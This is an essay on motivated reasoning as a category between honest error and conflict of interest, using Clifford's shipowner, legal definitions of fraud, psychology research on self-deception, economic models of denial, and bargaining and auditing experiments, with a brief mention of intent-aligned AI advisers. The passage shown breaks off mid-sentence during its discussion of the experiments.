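# Motivated reasoning as a middle category between honest error and conflict of interest

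## What are honest error, conflict of interest and motivated reasoning?

Motivated reasoning means letting the conclusion one wants shape how one gathers and weighs evidence, usually without noticing. A belief formed or sustained this way is a motivated belief, and the person who holds it is sincere. The idea matters most when someone with power over others makes a decision that ends in disaster. Observers then tend to ask whether the decision came from an honest mistake or from self-interest, and a motivated belief fits neither category well.

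The standard example of motivated reasoning predates the psychological research on it. In 1877 the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford opened his essay *The Ethics of Belief* with a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea. The ship is old and was not well built, and an overhaul would be expensive. The owner's doubts make him unhappy, so he gets rid of them by telling himself that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will look after the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders and contractors of dishonesty. He acquires "a sincere and comfortable conviction" that the ship is safe and watches it leave with good wishes for the passengers. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

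Clifford finds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. He accepts that the owner was sincere but gives this no weight, because the owner "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He would judge the owner just as harshly if the ship had arrived safely. For Clifford, blame depends on how a person came to a belief, and the owner came to his by stifling his doubts. The description is useful even to someone who disagrees with the verdict, because neither "honest error" nor "conflict of interest" fits the owner.

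An honest error is a false belief that someone reaches without being influenced by their own interests. Clifford's shipowner, by contrast, already had worrying evidence, and each step he took led him away from it, towards the belief that saved him money. In an unsigned reply to Clifford in *The Spectator*, the London weekly, in January 1877, the writer compared the owner with a friend who plans to sail in the ship himself and dismisses the rumours because he trusts the owner's word. The friend holds the same false belief on no better evidence, but his error is at worst "a generous mistake". In the writer's view, the owner is guilty of "interested credulity", because he knew which way his interests would push his beliefs and should have been on his guard. The writer also described a man with his whole fortune in a business who hears a plausible report that it is fraudulent, and whose self-interest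 prompts him to disbelieve it. The shipowner's fault is therefore that he lets his interests decide what he believes, rather than that he believes too easily.

*The Spectator*'s example of innocent credulity, Columbus, is less convincing. He thought that Asia stretched much further east than it does and that the globe was smaller than it is, and both mistakes made his voyage look feasible. But he badly wanted the voyage, and he bargained for titles and a tenth of the revenue from it. Interested credulity would produce roughly this pattern, in which both errors support what he wanted to believe. Nobody can now say whether he would have read the geographers differently if he had had nothing to gain, and the same difficulty comes up in most real cases.

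"Fraud" does not fit the shipowner either, at least as English law defines it. The leading case is *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company in Plymouth had told investors in a prospectus that the company had the right to run its trams by steam. It needed the consent of the Board of Trade, which the Board largely withheld. An investor sued for deceit and won in the Court of Appeal, but the House of Lords reversed that decision because the directors had honestly believed their statement. Lord Herschell held that fraud requires a false statement that the speaker makes knowingly, or without believing it, or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He treated recklessness as a form of not believing, since a person who does not care whether a thing is true can hardly believe it. A false statement that the speaker honestly believes is therefore not fraud, even if the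 grounds for it are insufficient, though flimsy grounds may be evidence that the speaker never believed it.

By that test, an owner who sincerely assures the emigrants that his ship is sound does not deceive them, though a court might still find him negligent. The tramway directors also had something to gain, because they were selling shares. Lord Herschell's category of honest belief covers both people who were simply wrong and people whose interests contributed to their error, and he did not need to separate them for his purposes.

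Rules on scientific misconduct sort people in much the same way. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) guides institutions through a regulation that defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and excludes "honest error or differences of opinion". An institution that finds honest error may close the case. For cases with many allegations, the Office recommends checking, among other things, whether most of the errors changed the data to fit the hypothesis. This is a good check because careless errors should go both for and against the hypothesis. But a one-sided pattern could come equally from a scientist who invented numbers or from one who rechecked only the readings that disappointed her and sincerely thought she was being careful. A committee can use the check to help distinguish plain error from something else, but not to tell which of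 those two scientists it is dealing with.

### A situation and an accusation

The phrase that people usually set against "honest mistake" is "conflict of interest", and it has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In the research literature, "conflict of interest" refers to a situation. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, gave the standard definition in 1993. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes him as defining it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain. In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the US National Academies, adopted a similar definition. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* gives the committee's version, which defines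 a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of such undue influence on professional judgment or actions.

A conflict of interest requires only a risk that judgment will be improperly influenced. A doctor who buys shares in a drug company, and who may prescribe its drugs, has a conflict from the day she buys them, even if every prescription she writes afterwards is beyond reproach. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, writes that the conflict is "not an occurrence but a set of circumstances". Saying that someone has a conflict therefore implies nothing about their motives. Thompson leaves motives out for practical reasons, because inquiring into them would intrude on people's privacy and outsiders could seldom reach a confident answer. This makes sense for someone writing rules in advance, but it is less help to someone who wants to know, after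 a ship has sunk, what its owner was thinking.

Thompson says that when a secondary interest distorts a judgment, the matter is no longer simply a conflict of interest and becomes a different kind of offence, such as negligence, abuse of power, scientific misconduct, dishonesty or bribery. The National Academies mention malpractice, scientific misconduct and kickbacks. Both acknowledge that people may be unaware of what is influencing them. Yet someone unknowingly swayed by his interests has no obvious place on either list, except perhaps under negligence or malpractice, and those terms describe the quality of his conduct without explaining how he came to believe what he did.

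The secondary interest need not be money. Thompson includes professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family and students. He explains that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts more. People in power, such as generals and ministers, may have their reputations at stake in a decision even when they have nothing to gain financially. In *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji also count "invisible" conflicts, in which loyalty to a nation, a team or an ethnic group feels like an obligation and nobody thinks of it as an interest.

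If every attachment counts, everyone has an interest in everything, and the term no longer distinguishes people who have a conflict from those who don't. Treating conflicts as a matter of degree partly solves this problem. Thompson and the National Academies both judge the likelihood of undue influence by how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. By the last criterion, a laboratory technician poses little risk, a principal investigator poses considerably more, and a head of government deciding on a war would presumably rank near the top.

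In everyday speech, by contrast, "conflict of interest" is often an accusation. People who say after a scandal that an official "had a conflict of interest" often mean that he knew better and did it for the money. That is knowing self-interest, or deceit, which means acting for one's own gain while aware that the stated justification is false. Issues in Science and Technology's *Conflicts of Interest in Human Subjects Research* traces part of the confusion in biomedicine to the 1980s, when the public first heard of such conflicts through misconduct cases whose perpetrators also had money at stake in their results. A congressional committee paired the two in the title of its 1990 report, *Are Scientific Misconduct and Conflicts of Interest Hazardous to Our Health?* The National Academies observe that doctors and researchers sometimes take offence when told they have a conflict, and that some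 institutions prefer the term "relationships with industry". Those who object evidently hear a charge against their character, since a mere description of their circumstances would not need a euphemism.

### Two questions in place of one

An honest mistake and a conflict of interest can therefore occur together, though people often treat them as alternatives, because the first describes a person's state of mind and the second describes their situation. The shipowner had a large stake in the answer and also believed what he said.

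It is clearer to ask two questions. Was an interest in play? And did the person know that the claim was false?

| | Did not know the claim was false | Knew the claim was false |
|---|---|---|
| **No interest in play** | Honest error: a stranger with no stake takes the ship to be sound | A lie with nothing to gain from it, such as an idle hoax |
| **An interest in play** | Motivated belief: Clifford's shipowner | Knowing self-interest (deceit): an owner who knows the ship is rotten and sends her out anyway |

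Conflict of interest, as Thompson and the National Academies define it, covers the whole bottom row, and "honest", in the loose sense of "not lying", covers the whole left-hand column. This overlap partly explains why arguments after a disaster so often go unresolved. The critic proves that someone stood to profit, the defender proves that the person meant what they said, and each thinks this answers the other.

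The table oversimplifies in at least two places. The first is the bottom-left box, which can contain honest errors as well as motivated beliefs. An owner with money at stake can misread a survey in the same way he would have with no money at stake, and that is an honest error that happens to be profitable. Contracts and share registers can show that an interest existed, but it is much harder to show that the interest influenced the belief, and the table does not show this.

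The word "knew" is also a weak point. Clifford's owner begins the story with real doubts and ends it with none, so whether he knew depends on when one asks him. If he had sent the ship off while he still thought it probably unsound, and had assured the passengers that it was safe, he would belong on the right. Some people also practise wilful ignorance, which is choosing not to learn something because knowing it would make a profitable act harder to justify. An owner might, for example, decline to order a survey for fear of what it would find. He may be able to say truthfully that he did not know the ship was rotten, but he may not have believed it was sound either. Lord Herschell's remark about people who do not care whether a thing is true suggests that at least some such owners did not.

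How many cases belong in the bottom-left box remains an empirical question. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, thought a great many did, though this was an informed judgment rather than a measurement. In a 1983 passage that Chugh and colleagues quote, he wrote that most of the bias arising from people's occupations cannot correctly be described as "rooted in dishonesty", which perhaps makes it "more insidious than if it were".

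The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Someone who is simply mistaken may need only better information. A shipowner with an open mind, for example, will probably repair his ship if he is given a surveyor's report. A deceiver already has the information, but the prospect of a penalty may stop him. Dana, in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, describes closer monitoring and harsher punishment as the natural response for anyone who regards people swayed by money as corrupt, or as having weighed costs and benefits. The aim is to make the lapse no longer worthwhile.

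Neither remedy obviously works on Clifford's shipowner. He reasoned his way around unwelcome information, and he might do the same with more. A penalty for losing the ship would worry him less than it should, because he is sure he won't lose it. Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to be enough either. Dana reports an experiment in which researchers explained self-serving bias to negotiators and tested that they had understood. The explanation did little to help them reach settlements, and although they got better at seeing the bias, they saw it mostly in their opponents. So it is unclear what cures a motivated belief, or whether a cure is the right goal.

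One possible remedy is a better adviser, which may now be an AI system. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf an adviser or agent acts. An obedient AI adviser tries to do what its principal wants and does not act on values of its own against the principal's wishes. Building AI of this kind is the aim of intent alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) called it simply "alignment" and defined an AI A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He was calling it "intent alignment" by the time of an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns the assistant's motives and not its knowledge, so an assistant that mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned. Christiano admits that "what H wants" is hard to pin down. The shipowner, for example, wants a safe ship but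 also wants to hear that the ship he has is safe. Value alignment is the different aim of building AI that acts on good values, even where these differ from what the principal wants.

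## How does a person come to believe what serves their interests?

Clifford's shipowner needed reasons to believe that his ship was sound, and he found some in the storms it had survived and the presumed honesty of its builders. This need for reasons is central to Kunda's (1990) *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the starting point for much later psychology. Kunda distinguishes two goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Kunda argues that people with a directional goal still try to be rational. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They don't notice that they have used a one-sided selection of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have made a decent case for the opposite conclusion.

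### Building the case

People can come to believe what serves their interests by selectively searching their memories. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way, then asked them all for memories of their own behaviour. Those who had been led to favour introversion produced more introverted memories, and in a companion study they produced them faster. Kunda suspects that wishes may only affect which question people ask. A person who hopes to be an extravert asks "Am I extraverted?", and people testing any hypothesis tend to look for cases that fit it. In one experiment she cites, people still judged unwelcome research too harshly when told to be objective, but not when asked how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. They were evidently able to look for evidence against their preferred view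 but had not thought to do so.

Kunda mostly leaves aside how people search for information outside their own heads. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) discuss this in *Mindful Economics* as "strategic ignorance". Many people at risk of Huntington's disease or HIV refuse a free, accurate and anonymous test, and investors look up their portfolios much more often on days when the market has risen. Such avoidance closely resembles wilful ignorance, although the patient who avoids a test does so to protect his peace of mind, not to keep an excuse.

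People hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men who drank a lot and men who drank little did not differ in this way. In a later study, people with reason to dislike a finding about caffeine listed fewer strengths in the research behind it and rated its methods as less sound. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, follow the psychologist Thomas Gilovich in saying that people ask "Can I believe it?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe it?" about a claim they dislike.

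Memory then distorts the information a person has taken in. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which people answered four questions from an IQ test and two months later tried to recall how they had done, with a reward for accuracy. They were six times as likely to remember a wrong answer as right as they were to remember a right answer as wrong. The experimenters also asked about two questions the participants had never seen, and 56% "remembered" answering these correctly, compared with 9% who "remembered" getting them wrong.

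In the 1970s several psychologists objected to findings of this kind, arguing that people reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seem likely given what they already believe, and that wanting has nothing to do with it. A heavy coffee drinker, for example, may have sensible grounds for doubting that coffee is dangerous. The caffeine study partly answers this objection, since the men presumably held the same views about coffee as the women. Experiments that assign the motive at random answer it better. Kunda and a colleague showed people a contestant with a perfect score in a history quiz, and told some that he would be their partner and others that he would be their opponent. The future opponents rated his ability lower than the future partners did. They also thought that luck mattered more in the quiz and that the average student was better at history, the beliefs they would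 need to explain away a perfect score.

Even so, the future opponents rated him above average. Kunda repeatedly found limits like this, and concluded that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Similarly, supporters of a losing team keep their faith in it if reminded of a fluke that may have decided the game, but lose some of that faith if there was no fluke. So a convenient belief needs evidence that can be read in more than one way. The prospects of a war or the value of a new kind of security leave far more open to interpretation than water in a ship's hold does.

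Kunda thought the case that desires affect beliefs was considerably stronger than the case for biased search, her explanation of how they do so. She did not claim to have proved that explanation. A biased search can't be observed directly, and she called the evidence for it mostly indirect.

### Why the person does not notice

Moore and Loewenstein start from a common distinction between automatic and controlled mental processes. Automatic processes are fast, effortless and involuntary, and people cannot observe them through introspection. Vision is the standard example, since nobody can choose not to recognise a face or explain how they did it. Controlled processes are slow and tiring, and people can usually give some account of them. Moore and Loewenstein argue that in many conflicts of interest, self-interest works automatically while professional duty has to be thought about. An auditor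 immediately wants to please a friendly client, but he has to remind himself to consider the client's shareholders, who are numerous and unknown to him. Self-interest therefore acts first and biases the deliberation that ought to correct it.

They ran no new experiment and did not think the pattern held for every conflict of interest or every person. The studies they draw on are suggestive, but tested situations quite unlike business decisions. In one, people holding a seven-digit number in their heads chose cake over fruit salad more often than people holding a two-digit number, apparently because they had less attention to spare for resisting the cake.

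In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan warns against assuming that slower, more careful thinking is the cure, because motives can steer deliberate analysis as well as gut reactions. Bénabou and Tirole report that in his own research, people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy were less prone than others to self-serving errors on neutral questions, but more prone to them on gun control and climate change. That result concerns politics, where a mistaken opinion has almost no consequences for the person who holds it, so it may not carry over to a manager with a budget. But it fits Kunda's account rather well. If people need a respectable case before they can believe what suits them, those who are good at making cases should find it easier to believe what suits them.

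The two accounts are compatible if people's interests quickly determine which question they ask, and they then deliberate like lawyers to answer it. It is still puzzling that people who recognize this in others see less of it in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked people how far various biases affected them and how far they affected the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. People rated themselves as less biased than any of these. In a follow-up study, participants who had just tended to rate themselves above average stood by their ratings.

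Pronin (2007) attributes the blind spot partly to self-flattery and partly to two mistakes. People check themselves for bias by looking inward, and because bias mostly operates outside awareness, they find none and conclude that they are unbiased. They also assume that they see things as they are, so anyone who disagrees must be the biased one. The negotiators in Dana's account, who learned about self-serving bias and then detected it in their opponents, were making both mistakes. The accountants' representative who told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being", may have been making them too. He had no doubt examined his conscience and found it clear, as one would expect whether or not he was right.

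### Does anyone set out to fool themselves?

Some philosophers take the word "self-deception" fairly literally, as lying to oneself. On their intentional accounts, the self-deceiver at some level recognises the unwelcome truth and tries to believe something else. Donald Davidson argued that this recognition starts the process, and that a mind can hold both beliefs by keeping them apart. One difficulty is that a liar disbelieves what he tells his victim, so the shipowner would have to believe both that his ship was unsound and that it was sound. It is also hard to see how someone could be fooled by a trick he knows he is playing on himself.

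Alfred Mele's *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) avoids both problems by not requiring self-deception to be intentional. For Mele, a person deceives himself if his motives bias how he treats the relevant evidence, this treatment causes him in the ordinary way to acquire a false belief, and the evidence he has favours the opposite. He need never have believed the truth or planned anything. Mele borrows from psychologists the idea that people demand less proof for a belief when wrongly rejecting it would harm them more than wrongly accepting it. If the shipowner wrongly decides that the ship is unsound, he pays for a needless overhaul. If he wrongly decides that it is sound, other people drown and he collects the insurance. He therefore comes to demand less proof that the ship is sound than that it is unsound.

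The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected that people come to believe only some of the things they want to be true, and that an intention would explain which ones. Mele can reply that the consequences of error differ from case to case. Kunda's limit also helps him, since many wishes have no respectable case behind them. Mele's account seems the better default, because none of the steps in the experiments above requires anyone to intend a false belief. It may not cover every case, though. Clifford's shipowner actively stifles his doubts, which sounds at least half deliberate, and a person can certainly arrange to forget something by avoiding every reminder of it.

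The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers asked why people are capable of self-deception at all, since a creature that misreads its surroundings ought to do worse than one that sees them accurately. He suggested in 1976, and he and the psychologist William von Hippel later argued at length, that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A person who believes his own story doesn't look nervous telling it and doesn't have to keep track of a second version.

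Bénabou and Tirole report an experiment that supports him. People took a demanding test, and some learned that they could later earn money by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well. These people became 50% more overconfident about their results than the rest and paid less attention to accurate feedback. Their overconfidence also helped them persuade others, who gave them higher ratings.

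The main evidence against the theory that self-deception evolved to help people persuade others is that people are bad at catching liars. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 reports in 2006 and found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If ordinary lies succeed this often, a liar gains little by believing them. Von Hippel and Trivers reasonably replied that such experiments mostly involve trivial lies between strangers who cannot question each other. But people also deceive themselves when they have nobody to persuade, as when someone refuses an anonymous HIV test. Trivers could say that self-deception evolved for persuasion and later came to serve other purposes, but that makes the theory hard to test. The persuasion experiment shows that the prospect of persuading others can inflate a belief, but not that self-deception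 evolved for this reason or that persuasion accounts for most of it today.

### What denial is worth

Bénabou and Tirole treat beliefs as goods. Holding a belief can give a person hope, self-respect, motivation or the power to convince others, but it also leads to bad decisions. Their model has three periods. In the first, the person receives good or bad news and either takes it in accurately or distorts it. In the second, he acts on the resulting belief and lives with it, and in the third he finds out the truth. They call the failure to take in bad news "reality denial". Dividing the process into periods makes self-deception less strange, because an earlier self is misleading a later one. They leave open whether he does so consciously.

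The person need not be naive about himself. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, gives a formula for how confident someone should be when he remembers the news as good:

q / (q + χ(1 − q)(1 − λ))

Here q is the chance that the news was good, λ is the share of bad news that the person faces honestly, and χ runs from 0 for someone with no idea of his own habits to 1 for someone who knows them perfectly. Suppose news is good 80% of the time and he suppresses half of the bad news. If he has no self-knowledge, he ends up certain that the news was good. If he has perfect self-knowledge, he is still 89% sure, even when he has suppressed bad news, because he cannot tell those times from the times when the news was good.

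Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. A manager can go ahead with a project that will pay him 100. He has just received a warning of a 50% chance of a serious loss, most of which would fall on other people. His own share of the loss would be 10, so his expected loss is 5. If he goes ahead with the risk clearly in mind, he loses self-respect worth 120. If he talks himself out of the warning, the effort and unease are equivalent to losing 20.

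| What the manager does | Pay | Self-respect or cost of denial | Expected share of the loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces the risk and goes ahead | 100 | −120 | −5 | −25 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denies the risk and goes ahead | 100 | −20 | −5 | 75 |
| Has no conscience, knows the risk and goes ahead | 100 | 0 | −5 | 95 |
| Denies the risk and goes ahead, with a share of 200 | 100 | −20 | −100 | −20 |

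If denial were impossible, this manager's conscience would stop him. Because he can deny the risk at little loss to himself, he goes ahead. The manager with no conscience also goes ahead, but he has no use for denial and is simply a deceiver. So of the two, only the decent manager has a motive to believe something false. On these figures, anyone who would lose more than 20 in self-respect does better by denying the risk than by facing it and going ahead.

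The cost of denial corresponds to Kunda's limit. It is low when the evidence is ambiguous and excuses are plentiful, and it rises as the evidence becomes harder to explain away. Denial no longer benefits the manager once its cost exceeds 95. His share of the loss also matters. If his share is 200, he expects to lose 100, denial leaves him at −20, and he stops. The turning point is a share of 160.

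That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation uses the true odds and so describes the manager only when the warning arrives. Once he is in denial, he thinks the loss is unlikely, and a share of 200 worries him much less. The calculation also assumes that stopping would save him the money. Bénabou and Tirole show that a large stake has the opposite effect when the person has already sunk it in something he cannot easily sell, because facing the news then means facing a loss he can no longer avoid. This may be one reason people who packaged mortgages for a living bought houses near the top of the American housing boom.

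### How organisations spread convenient beliefs

The people a manager works with change what he can believe. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressure on professionals to slant their conclusions, which most of them don't notice. They imagine an auditor who one year allows an accounting practice that barely complies with the rules. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third year he approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth year he and the client are jointly covering up what they have done.

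Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Experimental evidence supports the general idea that small steps make larger ones easier. Moore and Loewenstein cite a study in which Californian homeowners who had agreed to put a small sign in their window were far more willing, two weeks later, to accept a large and ugly billboard in the garden. The auditing example also illustrates how motivated belief can turn into deceit. The auditor is sincere in the first year but no longer sincere by the fourth, and it would be hard to say exactly when he changed.

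The auditor's surroundings make each step easier. The client chooses him, can dismiss him, and may one day offer him a job. He must justify himself mainly to clients and superiors whose wishes he already knows. Moore and colleagues cite research in which this kind of pressure leads people to think up reasons for what their audience wants. By 1999 the large accounting firms were earning 66% of their revenue from services other than auditing, such as consulting. Studies disagree about whether the consulting fees biased audits.

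Moore and colleagues use the term "strategic issue cycling" to explain why outsiders don't put a stop to such arrangements. An industry lobbies for rules that suit it and defends them in terms of the public good. It then overreaches and harms people with enough influence to fight back, and a scandal leads to reform. When the anger fades, the lobbying resumes. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed strict limits on consulting by auditors. The accounting firms lobbied hard, forty-six members of Congress called or wrote to question the plan, and the Commission settled for making companies disclose the fees. Congress passed tougher legislation in 2002, after Enron, but even that required only the lead partner on an audit to rotate, not the firm.

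Issue cycling explains how a conflict of interest stays in place, not how a belief spreads. But lobbying works better when its arguments sound public-spirited, and people who have persuaded themselves can make such arguments in good faith. This is Trivers's idea applied to an industry. Good faith is not guaranteed, though. Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit wrote a letter to the Commission, in the name of Enron's chairman, praising Andersen's double role as valuable to investors.

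Bénabou's *Groupthink* directly models how belief spreads. Everyone in a group receives the same warning, so nobody is copying a better-informed colleague. Each member's eventual payoff is θ[αe + (1 − α)E], where e is the member's own effort, E is the others' average effort, and α is the weight on the member's own effort. The project's value, θ, is high (θH) if the news is good and low (θL) if it is bad.

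Whether denial spreads depends on θL, the project's return in bad times. If θL is above zero, the project still does some good in bad times, so colleagues who ignore the warning and keep working help the others. A footballer whose team-mates refuse to believe that the season is lost finds it easier to look at the league table, and denial limits itself. If θL is below zero, colleagues who carry on make things worse. An employee who suspects that her bank's loans are bad, and sees everyone around her making more of them, faces a grimmer future than if they had stopped, which gives her more reason not to think about it. Denial is therefore contagious, perversely, when it does harm, and Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion".

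A stronger condition tells us when the same group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left side is the ordinary temptation to believe the project is good, weighted by the chance of bad news. The right side is the damage a member suffers from other people's delusions. Suppose a project is worth 1 in good times and −1 in bad times, with a 90% chance of good news. The left side is then 0.2. If half of each member's result depends on the others, the right side is 0.5 and the condition holds. If only a tenth does, the right side is 0.1 and the condition fails. Even where the condition holds, both outcomes are possible only if members care moderately about hopeful feelings. Still, it is fairly clear from the model that the dangerous cases are close-knit groups with no easy way out, in ventures that usually go well and occasionally go terribly.

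Influence in such a group runs mostly downwards. A worker can lose her job because of her manager's delusions, but her own do the manager little harm. So workers tend to adopt the manager's attitude to bad news, without anyone ordering them to. Bénabou supported this with case studies and official inquiries, but acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm.

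An organisation may also end up full of people who believe what serves its interests without changing anyone's mind. A bank that rewards growth will tend to promote people who see good reasons to grow, and the doubters will leave or stay junior. There is little direct evidence for this. The closest Bénabou's article comes is a footnote on a model by the economist Eric Van den Steen, in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. Moore and colleagues add that competition favours organisations that pursue their own gain effectively, whatever most of their members would prefer.

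If employers often promote people whose errors are profitable, it is harder to tell what a disastrous leader was thinking. Suppose a man has always believed that house prices cannot fall, and he formed that belief when he had no stake in it. He is making an honest error, even if his employer promoted him because the error was profitable. His belief serves the interests of everyone around him, but his own interests need not have produced it.

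## Do people in experiments believe their own biased judgments?

Outside the laboratory it is hard to show that an interest shaped a belief, because people partly choose their interests. A man who already thinks that house prices cannot fall is more likely to take a job selling mortgages. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning interests at random. If people with opposite interests then interpret the same evidence differently, the interest, or something that came with it, must have caused the difference.

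Experimenters still have to find out whether people mean what they say, since a negotiator who names a high figure may be bluffing. They have mainly used two tests of sincerity. One is to ask for a further judgment in private and pay people if it is accurate. A bluffer loses money by keeping up the pretence, while someone who believes the figure will repeat it. The other is to vary when people learn what they stand to gain. A deceiver will say whatever earns him more, no matter when he hears about the payment. But someone who has to persuade himself needs to know the convenient answer while he is still weighing the evidence, because later he would have to overturn an opinion he had already formed.

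### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used both tests at once. Participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. In each pair, one person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both knew they had the same pages. Each guessed what a Texas judge had awarded based on the same material, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the actual award, which was $30,560. They then had half an hour to settle. The defendant started with $10 of real money and paid the plaintiff $1 for every $10,000 in the settlement, and every five minutes without agreement cost each player 50 cents in legal fees.

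Some pairs learned their sides before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and written down their guesses. The early group's guesses favoured their own sides, and these pairs more often failed to settle.

The late group were less biased, as expected, because they had no side when they guessed. Their guesses are a useful baseline for how people read the file when they have nothing to gain from either reading. If the early group had privately held the same view and had only been posturing, the bonus should have brought their guesses back to that baseline. The late group's behaviour in the negotiation is more informative. By then they had a side and the same reasons as anyone else to bargain hard, yet they settled more often, so their views had apparently not shifted fully to match their new interest. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture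 slides by an MIT economist, gives the reasoning behind the design, which is that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

The timing also dealt with a doubt about the team's earlier experiments, in which the people with the most biased guesses were the least likely to settle. The doubt was that stubborn people might both overrate their case and refuse to compromise. In this experiment, stubborn people were as likely to land in the late group as in the early one.

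The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. People again settled less often when they knew their side before reading, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication successful, partly because a self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for the entire drop in settlements, but that seems generous. The 1995 experiment is better evidence for the direction of the timing effect than for its size.

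*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment with the same lawsuit. The 98 business students who took part knew their side from the start and earned money or course points for guessing the award accurately. Students in half of the pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Plaintiffs in these pairs guessed an average of $4,676 more than the defendants they faced, compared with $21,783 in the other pairs. Only 4% of the pairs that listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

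Students who secretly knew how weak their case was would have learned nothing from making such a list. They had probably skipped over the weaknesses or given them little weight, as Kunda's account of one-sided searching would predict. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise trace the bias to selective evaluation of information. However, the instructions for the list also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than they expect, and told defendants the opposite, which was a fairly strong hint about how to adjust their guesses. A hint alone may not have much effect, since guesses did not improve in earlier work when Babcock and colleagues simply told people about the bias.

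### Paying for a private answer

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran three experiments for *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. In the first, they gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five accounting problems that US rules do not clearly settle. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for a potential outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

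The difference is modest but statistically significant (p = .037), and the circumstances should have reduced it. The auditors had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The auditors also said what they thought the right accounting would be. Those hired by the company gave answers somewhat more favourable to it, averaging 0.07 on a standardised scale against −0.10 for the rest. The article reports F(1,125) = 4.07 and p = .081 for this difference, but that F corresponds to a p of about .046, which would be significant at the usual .05 threshold. Recalculating from the printed averages and spreads, assuming equal group sizes, gives a p of roughly .07. The F value is therefore probably the mistake, and it is safer to treat the difference as unproven.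 The same recalculation for the approval rates agrees with the printed result.

Neither measure shows whether the auditors believed their own judgments. Nobody paid them for being right, and an auditor who privately thought the accounts improper might have approved them anyway to keep the client. Moore and colleagues therefore used a fictional sale in which they could pay participants for honesty.

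In Experiment 2, 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers worked in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same information about a company for sale. The buyer and seller published valuations, the agents endorsed these or suggested changes, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price. The experimenter also asked each agent for an impartial valuation in a private report that only the experimenter would see, and offered an extra $3 to anyone who came within $3 million of the valuation by a panel of eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors had valued the company at $14 million.

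Sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. These private valuations could no longer help their clients, and slanting them could only cost the agents money.

Experiment 3 repeated the procedure with another 112 people but paid every agent a flat fee. Some agents never met their clients, some sat next to them, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about home towns and hobbies. The agents' private valuations again differed by side, and how well agent and client knew each other made no clear difference. The buyers and sellers also gave private valuations this time and were paid for accuracy. Sellers averaged $18.4 million and buyers $11.0 million.

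In both experiments the agents also estimated how far their role had moved their private figure:

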